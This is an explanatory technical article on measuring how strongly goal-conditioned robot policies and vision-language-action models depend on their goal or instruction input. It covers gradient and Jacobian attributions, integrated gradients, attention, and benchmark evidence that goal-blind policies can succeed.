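# Measuring how much an agent's actions depend on its goal input with gradients and attention weights

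## What it means for an action to depend on a goal input

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes two inputs, the current state of the world and a separate goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, write it as $\pi(\cdot \mid s, g)$, a probability distribution over actions given the state $s$ and the goal $g$. An ordinary policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ has its task fixed in its weights, but the user of a goal-conditioned policy can change $g$ without changing anything else. However, a network can accept a goal and produce the same actions whatever the goal is. Zhou, Dong and Kao warn that adding a goal or an instruction to the input does not by itself produce a policy that follows it.

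Researchers use attributions and interventions to measure how much an agent's actions depend on its goal input. An attribution is a score that assigns part of a model's output to each part of its input. Researchers compute it from gradients (derivatives of the output with respect to the input), from attention weights (the numbers that set how much each position in a transformer network draws on every other position), or from small perturbations. In an intervention, the experimenter deliberately changes an input, an internal activation or a connection, then measures the change in output or behaviour. Attributions often take little compute and can cover every part of the input at once, but they can be wrong about the network. Researchers usually use interventions to check an attribution's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what actually drives the output.

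### Forms of the goal channel

The goal channel is the part of the input that carries the goal. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, it holds a target state, such as the coordinates where a block should end up or an image of the finished scene. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces this approach to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and Schaul and colleagues in 2015. Much of the work trains agents on a fixed set of recordings. The goals then come from hindsight relabelling, in which the trainer takes a state that the recorded agent later reached and labels it as the goal the agent had been pursuing.

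A goal can also be a single number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer to generate actions from past states, past actions and a desired return, meaning the total reward the user wants. At each step $t$ the network receives the return-to-go,

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

which is the reward still to come between now and the end of the episode at $T$. In training the recordings supply this number. In use, a person chooses it.

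The third common form is a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", which the network receives as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, covers all of these forms by defining a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact code, the only part of the pair that the policy receives, and $R_g$ is a function that the evaluator uses to measure progress towards the goal. A policy can score well on $R_g$ without using $z_g$.

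### Robot policies that take instructions

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations until it maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated action given the observation and the instruction. This imitation objective rewards matching the demonstrator's action and has no separate reward for using the instruction, so a network that can predict the action from the images alone is penalised little for ignoring the instruction.

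One of two recurring designs, used in *OpenVLA* (2024), treats robot control as text generation. A vision encoder turns the image into patch features, and a small projector maps these into the input space of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model that produces the action one token at a time. Each control step takes seven tokens, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* divides each continuous action dimension into 256 bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and assigns the bins to the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. To measure goal dependence, a researcher can use the model's probability for every bin but must choose which of the seven tokens to explain. Each later token also depends on the earlier ones, so the instruction can affect the gripper token through the translation tokens.

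The other design adds a separate action module. In π0.5 and the earlier *π0* (2024), this module is an "action expert", a second, much smaller set of transformer weights (300 million of π0's 3.3 billion parameters). It turns random noise into a block of continuous actions by flow matching, in which the network repeatedly predicts which direction to move the noisy actions. π0.5 takes ten such steps. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) separates the two parts more sharply. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer uses cross-attention (attention from one set of tokens to another) to read the resulting features, then outputs 16 actions at a time after four refinement steps. These models have no single token probability to differentiate. The measurer has to choose a refinement step and hold the starting noise fixed, or differences in noise will be mistaken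 for effects of the goal.

### Success without the goal

The standard test bed for such policies is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Three suites of ten tasks vary one thing each: the position of the target object (Spatial), its type (Object) or the task itself (Goal). The other hundred tasks mix all three, and later papers call ten long ones among them the Long suite. An attempt succeeds when a list of logical conditions holds, such as the bowl being on the plate. All ten tasks in the Goal suite have the same objects in the same layout, so only the instruction distinguishes "put the bowl on the stove" from "put the bowl on the plate".

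A high score on a benchmark of this kind can be weak evidence that a robot follows instructions, because a policy can score almost as well without them. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a goal-blind policy, one that never receives the goal. They took a VLA with a GR00T-style action module, masked the instruction throughout training, and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of household scenes, with 50 trials per task. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions.

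With 1,200 trials per policy, a 3.2-point gap is about one and a half standard errors if the trials are treated as independent, so the averages alone barely distinguish the two policies. Some individual tasks show much larger gaps, in both directions. When moving an object from a plate to a bowl, the policy with instructions succeeded in 60% of trials and the goal-blind policy in 26%. The goal-blind policy did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet, succeeding in 70% of trials compared with 46%.

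Lian and colleagues explain the small average gap by the way people collect robot data. An operator sets up a scene and repeats one task in it, so the scene gives the task away. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

If the image already determines the instruction, the action adds no information about the instruction, so $p(\ell \mid v, a)$ equals $p(\ell \mid v)$. Their ratio is then one, and the policy reduces to $p(a \mid v)$, which depends only on the image. The conditional mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, is zero.

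LIBERO gave them a natural control, because its suites differ in how far the scene gives the task away. They trained two separate networks, each on all four suites together, one with instructions and one with the instructions masked, and measured these success rates:

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
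| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, the goal-blind policy did about as well as a robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random. In the other three suites, scores hardly differed between a policy that uses its instruction and one that has none.

The goal-blind policy's score shows that a network can succeed on those 24 tasks without the instruction. It does not show whether the 47.8% policy, a different network that did receive instructions, used them. Lian and colleagues lean towards the stronger reading, that standard VLAs often do ignore language, but one of their own experiments complicates it. They trained on two large sets of real robot recordings, where the goal-blind policy fitted the demonstrated actions nearly as well as the full one (a loss of 0.13 against 0.08). They then ran the goal-blind policy in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks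 different from the training scenes. It almost never succeeded there, while the same architecture with instructions averaged 55.2%. Either the full policy was using language in the simulator or training with language had given it better visual features, and success rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) address the problem by changing the benchmark. In *LIBERO-PRO*, they point out that a LIBERO test task keeps the instruction, objects, background and success condition of its training task and moves the objects only slightly. Their version changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a typical run with four of these changes and 200 episodes for each combination of suite and change, which gives each success rate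 a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

Two of the changes, rewording the instruction and changing the task, involve the goal input. A policy that follows its instruction should act the same after the first and differently after the second. A policy that ignores its instruction will pass the rewording test perfectly, since the wording has no effect on it. It will fail when the task changes, but so will a policy that responds to the new instruction and lacks the skill to carry it out.

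### Four meanings of "depends on the goal"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating several different claims about dependence as one. The narrowest claim is that a tiny change in the goal changes the action, for example that the action changes when the target position moves by a millimetre. Gradients measure this through the goal Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the goal input, but only at the state and goal where it is computed. The question is a little artificial for instructions, because words don't vary continuously, so researchers differentiate instead with respect to the embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network.

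An action's sensitivity to small changes in the goal does not show whether a different goal would change the action. If a policy turns left for every target west of the robot and right for every target east of it, its derivative with respect to the target is zero almost everywhere, yet swapping a western target for an eastern one reverses the action. Conversely, an action can jitter in response to small changes of goal and still be the same on average for all goals. Zhou, Dong and Kao therefore treat the Jacobian as a local probe and state that it does not estimate the dependence across all goals. The direct test is an intervention that holds the state fixed, runs the policy with each goal and compares the actions. Comparing two goals takes one extra pass through the network. Attribution is useful when the measurer also wants to know which word or coordinate produced the difference. It needs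 a reference goal, either another goal or an empty one, against which to measure the effect of the actual goal.

The internal route by which the goal reaches the action may not be obvious. Given a broad command such as "put away the dishes", π0.5 first writes a subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement from that text. In Black and colleagues' formula, the action distribution depends on the subtask and not on the original command. An attribution that holds the subtask fixed would therefore give the command a score of zero, even though a different command could have led to a different subtask and so a different movement. Within a single pass, π0.5's image and prompt tokens also attend to each other, so an action token that attends only to the image may still pick up information from the instruction. Attention weights suggest candidate routes, but confirming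 one requires intervening on it, for example by replacing an internal activation or blocking the connection (attention knockout).

The last meaning concerns the outcome of the episode. All the measurements so far can be open-loop, meaning they examine one decision at a fixed state. A closed-loop measurement lets the agent act, so that each action changes the next state. Zhou and colleagues define success in LIBERO-PRO as the probability that the robot reaches, within $H$ steps, a state $s_t$ where $G(s_t, \ell) = 1$. A different instruction may change the arm's path but still leave the bowl on the same plate, or it may change one early movement by a few millimetres and cause a missed grasp. Finding out which of these will happen requires running the episodes, because an attribution computed at a single step can't determine it.

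Even then, the success rate can mislead, because the instruction appears in $G$ as well as in the policy's input. Suppose an experimenter replaces "put the bowl on the stove" with "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot repeats its old movement exactly. Scored under the new instruction, success drops from one to zero, although the robot's behaviour did not depend on the goal. If the experimenter instead blanks the instruction and keeps scoring by the old condition, the success rate of a policy that ignores the goal stays the same, and a drop suggests that the policy was using the instruction.

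## Gradients of the action with respect to the goal

To compute the goal Jacobian, the measurer fixes a state $s$ and a goal $g$, runs the policy and chooses an output $y$ to stand for the action. Automatic differentiation, the same procedure that trains the network, then gives this matrix and its counterpart for the state:

$$J_g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial g}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial y}{\partial s}.$$

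Each matrix has a row for every component of the action and a column for every component of the input. A norm reduces it to one number. Zhou, Dong and Kao use the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute values of all the entries, and report the goal's share of the total:

$$\text{goal share} = \frac{\lVert J_g\rVert_1}{\lVert J_g\rVert_1 + \lVert J_s\rVert_1}.$$

The measurement is an average over 1,024 random pairs of state and goal at each distance between them, because a single pair may be untypical. The result also depends on the choice of norm. For the policy $a = 2s + g$, the derivatives with respect to $s$ and $g$ are 2 and 1, so the goal's share is 1/3 if their absolute values are added and 1/5 if their squares are added.

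### Choosing the output

If the policy adds Gaussian noise to a continuous action, the natural output to differentiate is the mean action. Policies that pick from a list, such as OpenVLA with its 256 bins, compute an unnormalised score (a logit) $f_i$ for each option, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. The gradient of the chosen action's logit can be arbitrary, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function $h(s, g)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, because $e^h$ cancels, but changes every logit's gradient by the gradient of $h$. Adding $h = 100g$ can therefore give large logit gradients to a policy that ignores its goal. This can happen in ordinary training, since *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution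 Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs may produce networks with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

The added function cancels in the log-probability of the chosen action, which is therefore a safer output. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial g} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial g} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial g},$$

and this shrinks towards zero as $p_i$ approaches one. A policy that is 99.9% certain of turning left may have almost no gradient even if the goal is the reason for its certainty. The difference between two logits, say for left and right, equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The added function cancels there too, and certainty alone does not flatten the gradient, but the measurer has to name the alternative action. None of these outputs makes the gradient a fixed property of the behaviour.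 Srinivas and Fleuret also show that log-probability gradients can differ widely between networks whose log-probabilities hardly differ, as happens when one network's output has a small, rapid ripple in it.

Flow-matching policies offer the predicted velocity. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the set-up for π0.5 and a later GR00T model, N1.7. The network receives a mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ of noise $x_0$ and a demonstrated action $x_1$, and it learns to predict the velocity $v^\star = x_1 - x_0$. They needed a single number, so they used the squared error between the predicted velocity $v$ and the target. The derivative of that error is

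$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g}\lVert v - v^\star\rVert^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial g}\right)^{\!\top}(v - v^\star),$$

which is zero whenever the prediction is perfect, however strongly the velocity depends on the goal. Wulff and Cangelosi took their gradients from runs with corrupted instructions, where perfect predictions are unlikely, but the score still mixes dependence with accuracy. Differentiating the velocity itself avoids this. The velocity at one refinement step is only part of the finished action, though, and the derivative of the finished action requires backpropagation through every step.

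Some agents also estimate how much reward to expect, but the gradient of that estimate doesn't show how much the action depends on the goal. For example, moving a target further away in the same direction can lower the expected reward without changing the next action. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared the gradients of two outputs in Atari agents, the value of the situation and the advantage of each action over the others. In the submarine game Seaquest, the value gradients fell somewhat more on the oxygen bar and the advantage gradients more on the submarine. Both sets of gradients were very noisy, so this difference is suggestive at best.

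### The link to Fisher information

For one class of policies the size of the goal Jacobian has an exact statistical meaning. Suppose the action is Gaussian with mean $\mu(s,g)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Differentiating the log-probability of a sampled action gives

$$\nabla_g \log \pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{J_g^\top (a - \mu)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The Fisher information matrix is the average of this vector times its own transpose, over actions drawn from the policy. Since $(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top$ averages to $\sigma^2 I$, the result is

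$$\mathcal{I}(g) = \frac{J_g^\top J_g}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}\mathcal{I}(g) = \frac{\lVert J_g\rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\lVert J_g\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The matrix measures how fast the action distribution changes as the goal moves. A small shift $\delta$ of the goal changes the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top \mathcal{I}(g)\,\delta$. If the shift moves the mean action by 1 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the divergence is 0.5. With 10 cm of noise it is 0.005, and an observer could hardly tell the two goals apart from one action.

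Zhou, Dong and Kao use this link to motivate their measurements, but it doesn't apply to the share they report, which sums absolute values and leaves out the noise. Their flow-matching policies are not fixed-variance Gaussians either. If a goal changes only the spread of the actions, the Jacobian of the mean misses its effect.

### Units

In the example $a = 2s + g$, with everything in metres, the goal's share is 1/3. If the programmer records the goal in centimetres instead, the same policy becomes $a = 2s + 0.01\,g$, and the share drops to $0.01/2.01$, about 0.5%, even though the robot moves exactly as before.

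Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input removes the effect of units. Suppose states and goals both have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The scaled derivatives are $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for the state and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for the goal, so the goal's share is 1/3. Measuring the goal in centimetres gives the same share, because its scaled derivative is still $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. However, the scaled share depends on the sampled states and goals, because it compares the effects of their typical variation. If the goals have a standard deviation of only 0.1 m, the share falls to $0.1/1.1$, or 9%. A scaled share is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

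*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adding a constant to the input does not change raw gradients if the network compensates for it. For example, a robot might measure positions from the corner of the table instead of its centre. This shift can change scores that multiply the gradient by the input.

Statisticians have a further reason for scaling. They often describe an input's importance by its total Sobol index, the fraction of the output's variance in which that input plays a part, alone or together with others. Estimating the index takes many runs of the model. As *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) explains, averaged squared derivatives give an upper bound on it. For a single goal coordinate,

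$$S_g \le \frac{C_g\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\partial y/\partial g)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

where $C_g$, the Poincaré constant, depends only on the distribution of that coordinate. For a Gaussian it is the variance, so the numerator is the mean square of the derivative scaled by the standard deviation. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends the bound for cheap screening: when it is close to zero, the input can be ignored. A large bound proves nothing, because the true index may still be small. Sobol indices also assume independent inputs, whereas hindsight relabelling picks goals that the agent reached from the state in question.

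### Saturation

A policy that moves towards its target, with a smooth but steep switch between left and right, shows how small the gradient can be at a goal that fully determines the action:

$$a = \tanh\big(10(g - s)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial g} = \frac{10}{\cosh^2\big(10(g-s)\big)} = -\frac{\partial a}{\partial s}.$$

| Distance $g - s$ | Action | Derivative with respect to the goal | Goal's share |
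|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0018 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.00000008 | 50% |

At a distance of 1 the derivative is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, yet moving the goal to the other side of the agent, so that $g - s = -1$, reverses the action from $+1$ to $-1$. Judging by the derivative's size alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the goal has no effect. The share stays at 50% throughout because the state derivative shrinks at the same rate, so it can't be used to detect that both derivatives have almost vanished. Looking only at the share can also hide how weakly a policy responds to its inputs. The policies $a = 2s + g$ and $a = 0.001(2s + g)$ have the same share, but the second hardly responds to either input. A gradient study should therefore report both the share and the magnitude.

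Averaging over many goals helps if some of them fall in the steep region. With the state at 0 and goals spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, about 18% have a derivative above 1, and the root-mean-square derivative is 2.6. If the recordings contain only goals far to the left or right, averaging does not help. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a reference goal to the actual one.

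### Training on distant goals

Zhou, Dong and Kao used the goal's share to study how far ahead to pick the state that becomes the goal in hindsight relabelling. A policy that must reach distant goals needs to train on some of them. But policies trained on distant goals often perform badly, and it is hard to tell why, because distant goals are also harder to reach.

They separated the two with an oracle planner, a program that supplies optimal subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. They kept the task and the distance of the test goals constant and varied only the training goals. They did this in three ways: drawing the goals from a distribution that puts more weight on distant states, changing the maximum distance, and replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the goals with unrelated states from the recordings. The tests included simulated robot arms that had to arrange two, three or four cubes.

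Policies trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as the training goals grew more distant. Reinforcement-learning policies, which also use a learned estimate of how good each action is, declined less, and how much they declined depended on the training objective. Some policies still performed well when the training distribution included distant goals but favoured near ones, and the unrelated goals harmed every algorithm, so distance was only part of the explanation.

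The goal's share of the Jacobian fell along with performance. This held at matched distances between state and goal, including short ones, for both cloning and reinforcement learning and for both Gaussian and flow-matching policies. Mixing in unrelated goals also lowered the share. Differences in units matter less here than usual because the goals in these experiments are states and so have the same coordinates. Zhou, Dong and Kao add that low sensitivity to a distant goal can be correct, since a cube's exact final position need not matter before the robot has grasped it. They regard the loss of sensitivity to nearby goals as the fault.

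Their explanation rests on the conditional mutual information $I(A; G \mid S)$, which measures how much the goal reveals about the recorded action once the state is known. In recordings where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the action only on the current state, the action can affect the far future only through the near future. For a goal $k'$ steps ahead and a nearer one $k$ steps ahead, it follows that

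$$I(A_t; S_{t+k'} \mid S_t) \le I(A_t; S_{t+k} \mid S_t), \qquad k' > k.$$

A later goal carries strictly less information about the first action than an earlier one if different routes merge between them. Suppose an operator is equally likely to pick up the red cube or the blue one first and later places both. A goal a few steps ahead shows which cube is in the gripper, so it carries one bit of information about the first move, while the finished arrangement carries none. Information is also lost when the operator corrects a mistake, because the final state no longer shows it.

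They then bound how far the ideal policy $\pi^*$ can be from $\beta$, the average recorded behaviour in each state regardless of the goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*, \beta)^2\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A; G \mid S).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. $\Delta_Q$ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst recorded actions, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the policy respond less to that gap. Cloning uses no value estimates, so only the information term applies to it, which is consistent with its steeper decline. The first term also shrinks with distance to the goal when the only reward is at the goal and later rewards are discounted.

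The bound limits how much the ideal policy can use the goal on average over the training data. A flexible enough network could still respond strongly to near goals and weakly to distant ones, so the bound doesn't imply that a network must lose its sensitivity to nearby goals. Experiments found that real networks lose sensitivity to both near and distant goals.

Zhou, Dong and Kao also warn that the Jacobian does not estimate $I(A; G \mid S)$. The theorem concerns information in the recordings, whereas the Jacobian is a property of the trained network at one point. Even for the policy's own actions, the Jacobian can be nearly zero when the mutual information is high. In the saturated example, if the state is 0 and the goal is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the action identifies the goal with certainty, so the mutual information is one bit, but the derivative is $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

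### Copying another policy's Jacobians

Distant training goals could lower both goal sensitivity and success without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Zhou, Dong and Kao changed the sensitivity directly, using a method adapted from *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017). Sobolev training trains one network to match another's derivatives as well as its outputs.

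In their version, Sobolev bootstrapping, the teacher is a policy trained only on nearby subgoals $s_g$, and the student has to reach distant goals $g$. The student's training objective gains the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert J_s^{\text{student}}(s, g) - J_s^{\text{teacher}}(s, s_g)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The penalty matches only the state Jacobians, because teacher and student receive different goals. They added it to an existing algorithm, subgoal advantage-weighted bootstrapping (SAW), in which the student already copies the teacher's actions and gives more weight to useful subgoals. These are the average success rates in 16 simulated environments:

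| Environments | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze (medium, large, giant) | 97%, 85%, 68% | 96%, 83%, 73% |
| Ant maze (medium, large, giant) | 97%, 90%, 73% | 97%, 93%, 87% |
| Humanoid maze (medium, large, giant) | 88%, 46%, 35% | 90%, 57%, 39% |
| Cubes (one, two, three, four) | 72%, 40%, 4%, 0% | 86%, 57%, 30%, 3% |
| Scene with mixed objects | 63% | 74% |
| Button puzzle (3×3, 4×4) | 9%, 26% | 15%, 41% |

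Success rose in 13 environments, stayed the same in one and fell by one or two points in two. The mean rose from 56% to 64%. The student's goal Jacobian also grew in absolute size, although the penalty has no term for it. The student's sensitivity to the state became more selective as well. On a scripted, optimal run with three cubes, the student trained with the penalty was most sensitive to the relevant cube while approaching and grasping it, while plain SAW's sensitivity shifted only after the grasp.

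These results show that changing a policy's derivatives can improve its success, but it is less clear that the added sensitivity to the goal is responsible. From the derivatives, the student learns how the teacher would act in slightly different states, which is useful in any copying task. Czarnecki and colleagues had already seen this benefit in Atari agents that have no goal input. When they trained small networks to copy agents for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, matching derivatives made the copies more faithful on unseen episodes, especially when training data were scarce. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) also presents derivative matching as a general aid to copying networks.

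Zhou, Dong and Kao see evidence for a causal link in a simpler intervention, a uniform penalty on the size of the state Jacobian, which should raise the goal's share, all else equal. An $\ell_1$ penalty raised success with two cubes from 40% to 47% (standard deviations across runs were 7 and 10 points) and with three cubes from 4% to 5%. An $\ell_2$ penalty gave 37% and 4%. Copying the teacher's Jacobian gave 57% and 30%, so weakening the response to the state explains little of that gain. The gain more likely comes from which parts of the state the policy responds to, or from the teacher's extra information.

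They also tested whether the teacher helped because it was a smaller network than the student. A teacher with the student's own architecture gave the same 30% success with three cubes, but in the giant ant maze success dropped from 87% to 80%, so the smaller size helped somewhat there. Adding the penalty to a different algorithm, which generates its own subgoals, raised success from 21% to 47% in the large humanoid maze, but lowered it from 81% to 59% with one cube and left it at 3% with three. They suggest that poor subgoals gave the student noisy derivatives to copy.

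To isolate goal sensitivity, one could copy state Jacobians from an equally competent teacher that responds weakly to its goal. If the student still improved, the gain would come from the extra supervision. The method also trains more slowly than plain SAW, taking 1.75 hours rather than 0.46 for a million steps in the giant humanoid maze on one GPU.

### Goals made of words

All of these experiments used goals that can change by a small amount. An instruction is made of discrete words, so the gradient with respect to the embedding of "left" describes how the action would change if that embedding moved slightly, to a point that matches no word. The size of the gradient also depends on the scale of the embeddings, which is arbitrary. If all the embeddings are multiplied by ten and the weights applied to them are divided by ten, the policy stays the same but the gradient is one tenth the size.

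A short distance between embeddings does not imply a small difference in behaviour either. Wulff and Cangelosi swapped directional words in LIBERO instructions, such as "left" for "right", and measured the effect on up to 10,000 recorded steps with such words. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects of these swaps on action error were among the largest of all the changes they tried, yet the overall geometry of the internal activations stayed comparatively similar. They hypothesise that directional phrases lie close together in embedding space. They did not see this pattern clearly in π0.5.

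A gradient is easier to interpret when the measurer multiplies it by the difference between two real words:

$$y(e_{\text{right}}) - y(e_{\text{left}}) \approx (e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{left}})^\top \nabla_e\, y(e_{\text{left}}).$$

This product stays the same when the embeddings are rescaled, and it estimates the effect of a word swap that a user could make. The estimate is linear, so it is inaccurate when the network's output changes nonlinearly between the two words' embeddings. Attribution patching applies the same approximation to internal activations.

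Embedding gradients can still be useful for comparing steps within an episode, where the network and its embeddings stay fixed. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) divided the average gradient norm per instruction token by the average per image token at each step. They used this ratio to find the steps at which π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, rely most on language. Because it uses per-token averages, the ratio differs from the goal's share of the summed norms. With 20 instruction tokens and 500 image tokens, a ratio of one would give the instruction only about 4% of the sum.

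To check the ratio, they translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. Average success with OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% in English to between 51% and 65%. Steps with a higher gradient ratio in English tended to be those where translation changed the network's internal representation most. They then shifted the representation towards stored English examples, either at the steps with high ratios, at the same number of random steps, or at every step. Averaged over the nine languages, success was as follows:

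| Steps shifted | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Random | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| All | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| High gradient ratio | 67.8% | 81.1% |

The steps selected by the ratio mattered much more than random ones, and correcting the remaining steps as well brought no further gain. This supports using gradients to rank the steps of an episode by their sensitivity to language, but it does not validate any estimate of how much of the action comes from the instruction.

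A policy can also be sensitive to the words of an instruction without following them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined robot policies that kept going for the original target after the instruction named a new one, and measured how far various edits to the instruction moved the predicted actions inside the network. Random sentences generally moved them the most, including more than the name of another object in the scene. A large response to the goal input may therefore come from text that specifies no goal.

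## Integrated gradients and the choice of reference goal

Integrated gradients get round saturation by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry networks. For an output $F$, an actual input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the attribution to coordinate $i$ is

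$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the reference to its actual value. A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

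The exact attributions have a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. They add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

In the saturated example $a = \tanh(10(g - s))$, the state is at 0 and the goal is at 1. With a reference goal of $-1$, the action changes from $-1$ to $+1$ along the line from the reference goal to the actual goal, so the goal's attribution is 2. Nearly all of this attribution comes from a short stretch around $g = 0$, where the policy switches from left to right.

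The numerical sum can miss that stretch or give it too much weight. The attribution is 5.00 with four steps, 0.57 with five, 2.29 with ten and 2.00 with twenty. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the sum of the attributions roughly matches the actual difference in output. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

If the state stays fixed, completeness implies that the attributions to the goal sum to $F(s,g) - F(s,g')$, where $g'$ is the reference goal. Running the policy once with each goal gives this difference exactly, so integrated gradients are needed only to divide it among the goal's coordinates or words.

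Integrated gradients have some advantages over the goal Jacobian. The score does not depend on the goal's units, as long as the reference uses the same units, because a change of units multiplies $x_i - x'_i$ by some factor and divides the derivative by the same factor. A goal-blind policy scores exactly zero on every part of the goal, whatever the reference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this property as "dummy". But a policy that uses its goal can also score zero.

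### Moving the goal alone or the state as well

Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl only if the bowl is in view and the instruction names it. Let $s$ be 1 if the bowl is in view and $g$ be 1 if the instruction names it, with 0 otherwise, and let the score for reaching be $F = s \times g$. If the reference sets both inputs to 0, then $s = g = \alpha$ along the line, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_g = \int_0^1 s\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

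The state gets the other half of the credit. If the measurer instead holds $s$ at 1 and moves only the goal, the derivative is 1 along the whole path and the goal gets all the credit. Both calculations use the same policy, scene and instruction.

For this function, $\mathrm{IG}_g = (g - g')(s + s')/2$, so a reference with $s' = 0.5$ and $g' = 0$ gives the goal an intermediate share of 75%. None of these shares is the effect of removing the goal. Removing either the instruction or the bowl alone lowers the score by 1. These effects add up to 2, but the total change from the reference is only 1, so a complete method has to divide that change between the two inputs.

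The division of credit between state and goal depends on the route from the reference to the actual input. Changing the state first and then the goal gives the goal all the credit, and the opposite order gives it none. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values that the function treats interchangeably. They also describe an alternative from economics that averages over all the orders in which the inputs could change. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, if $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the average over orders gives each input half. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

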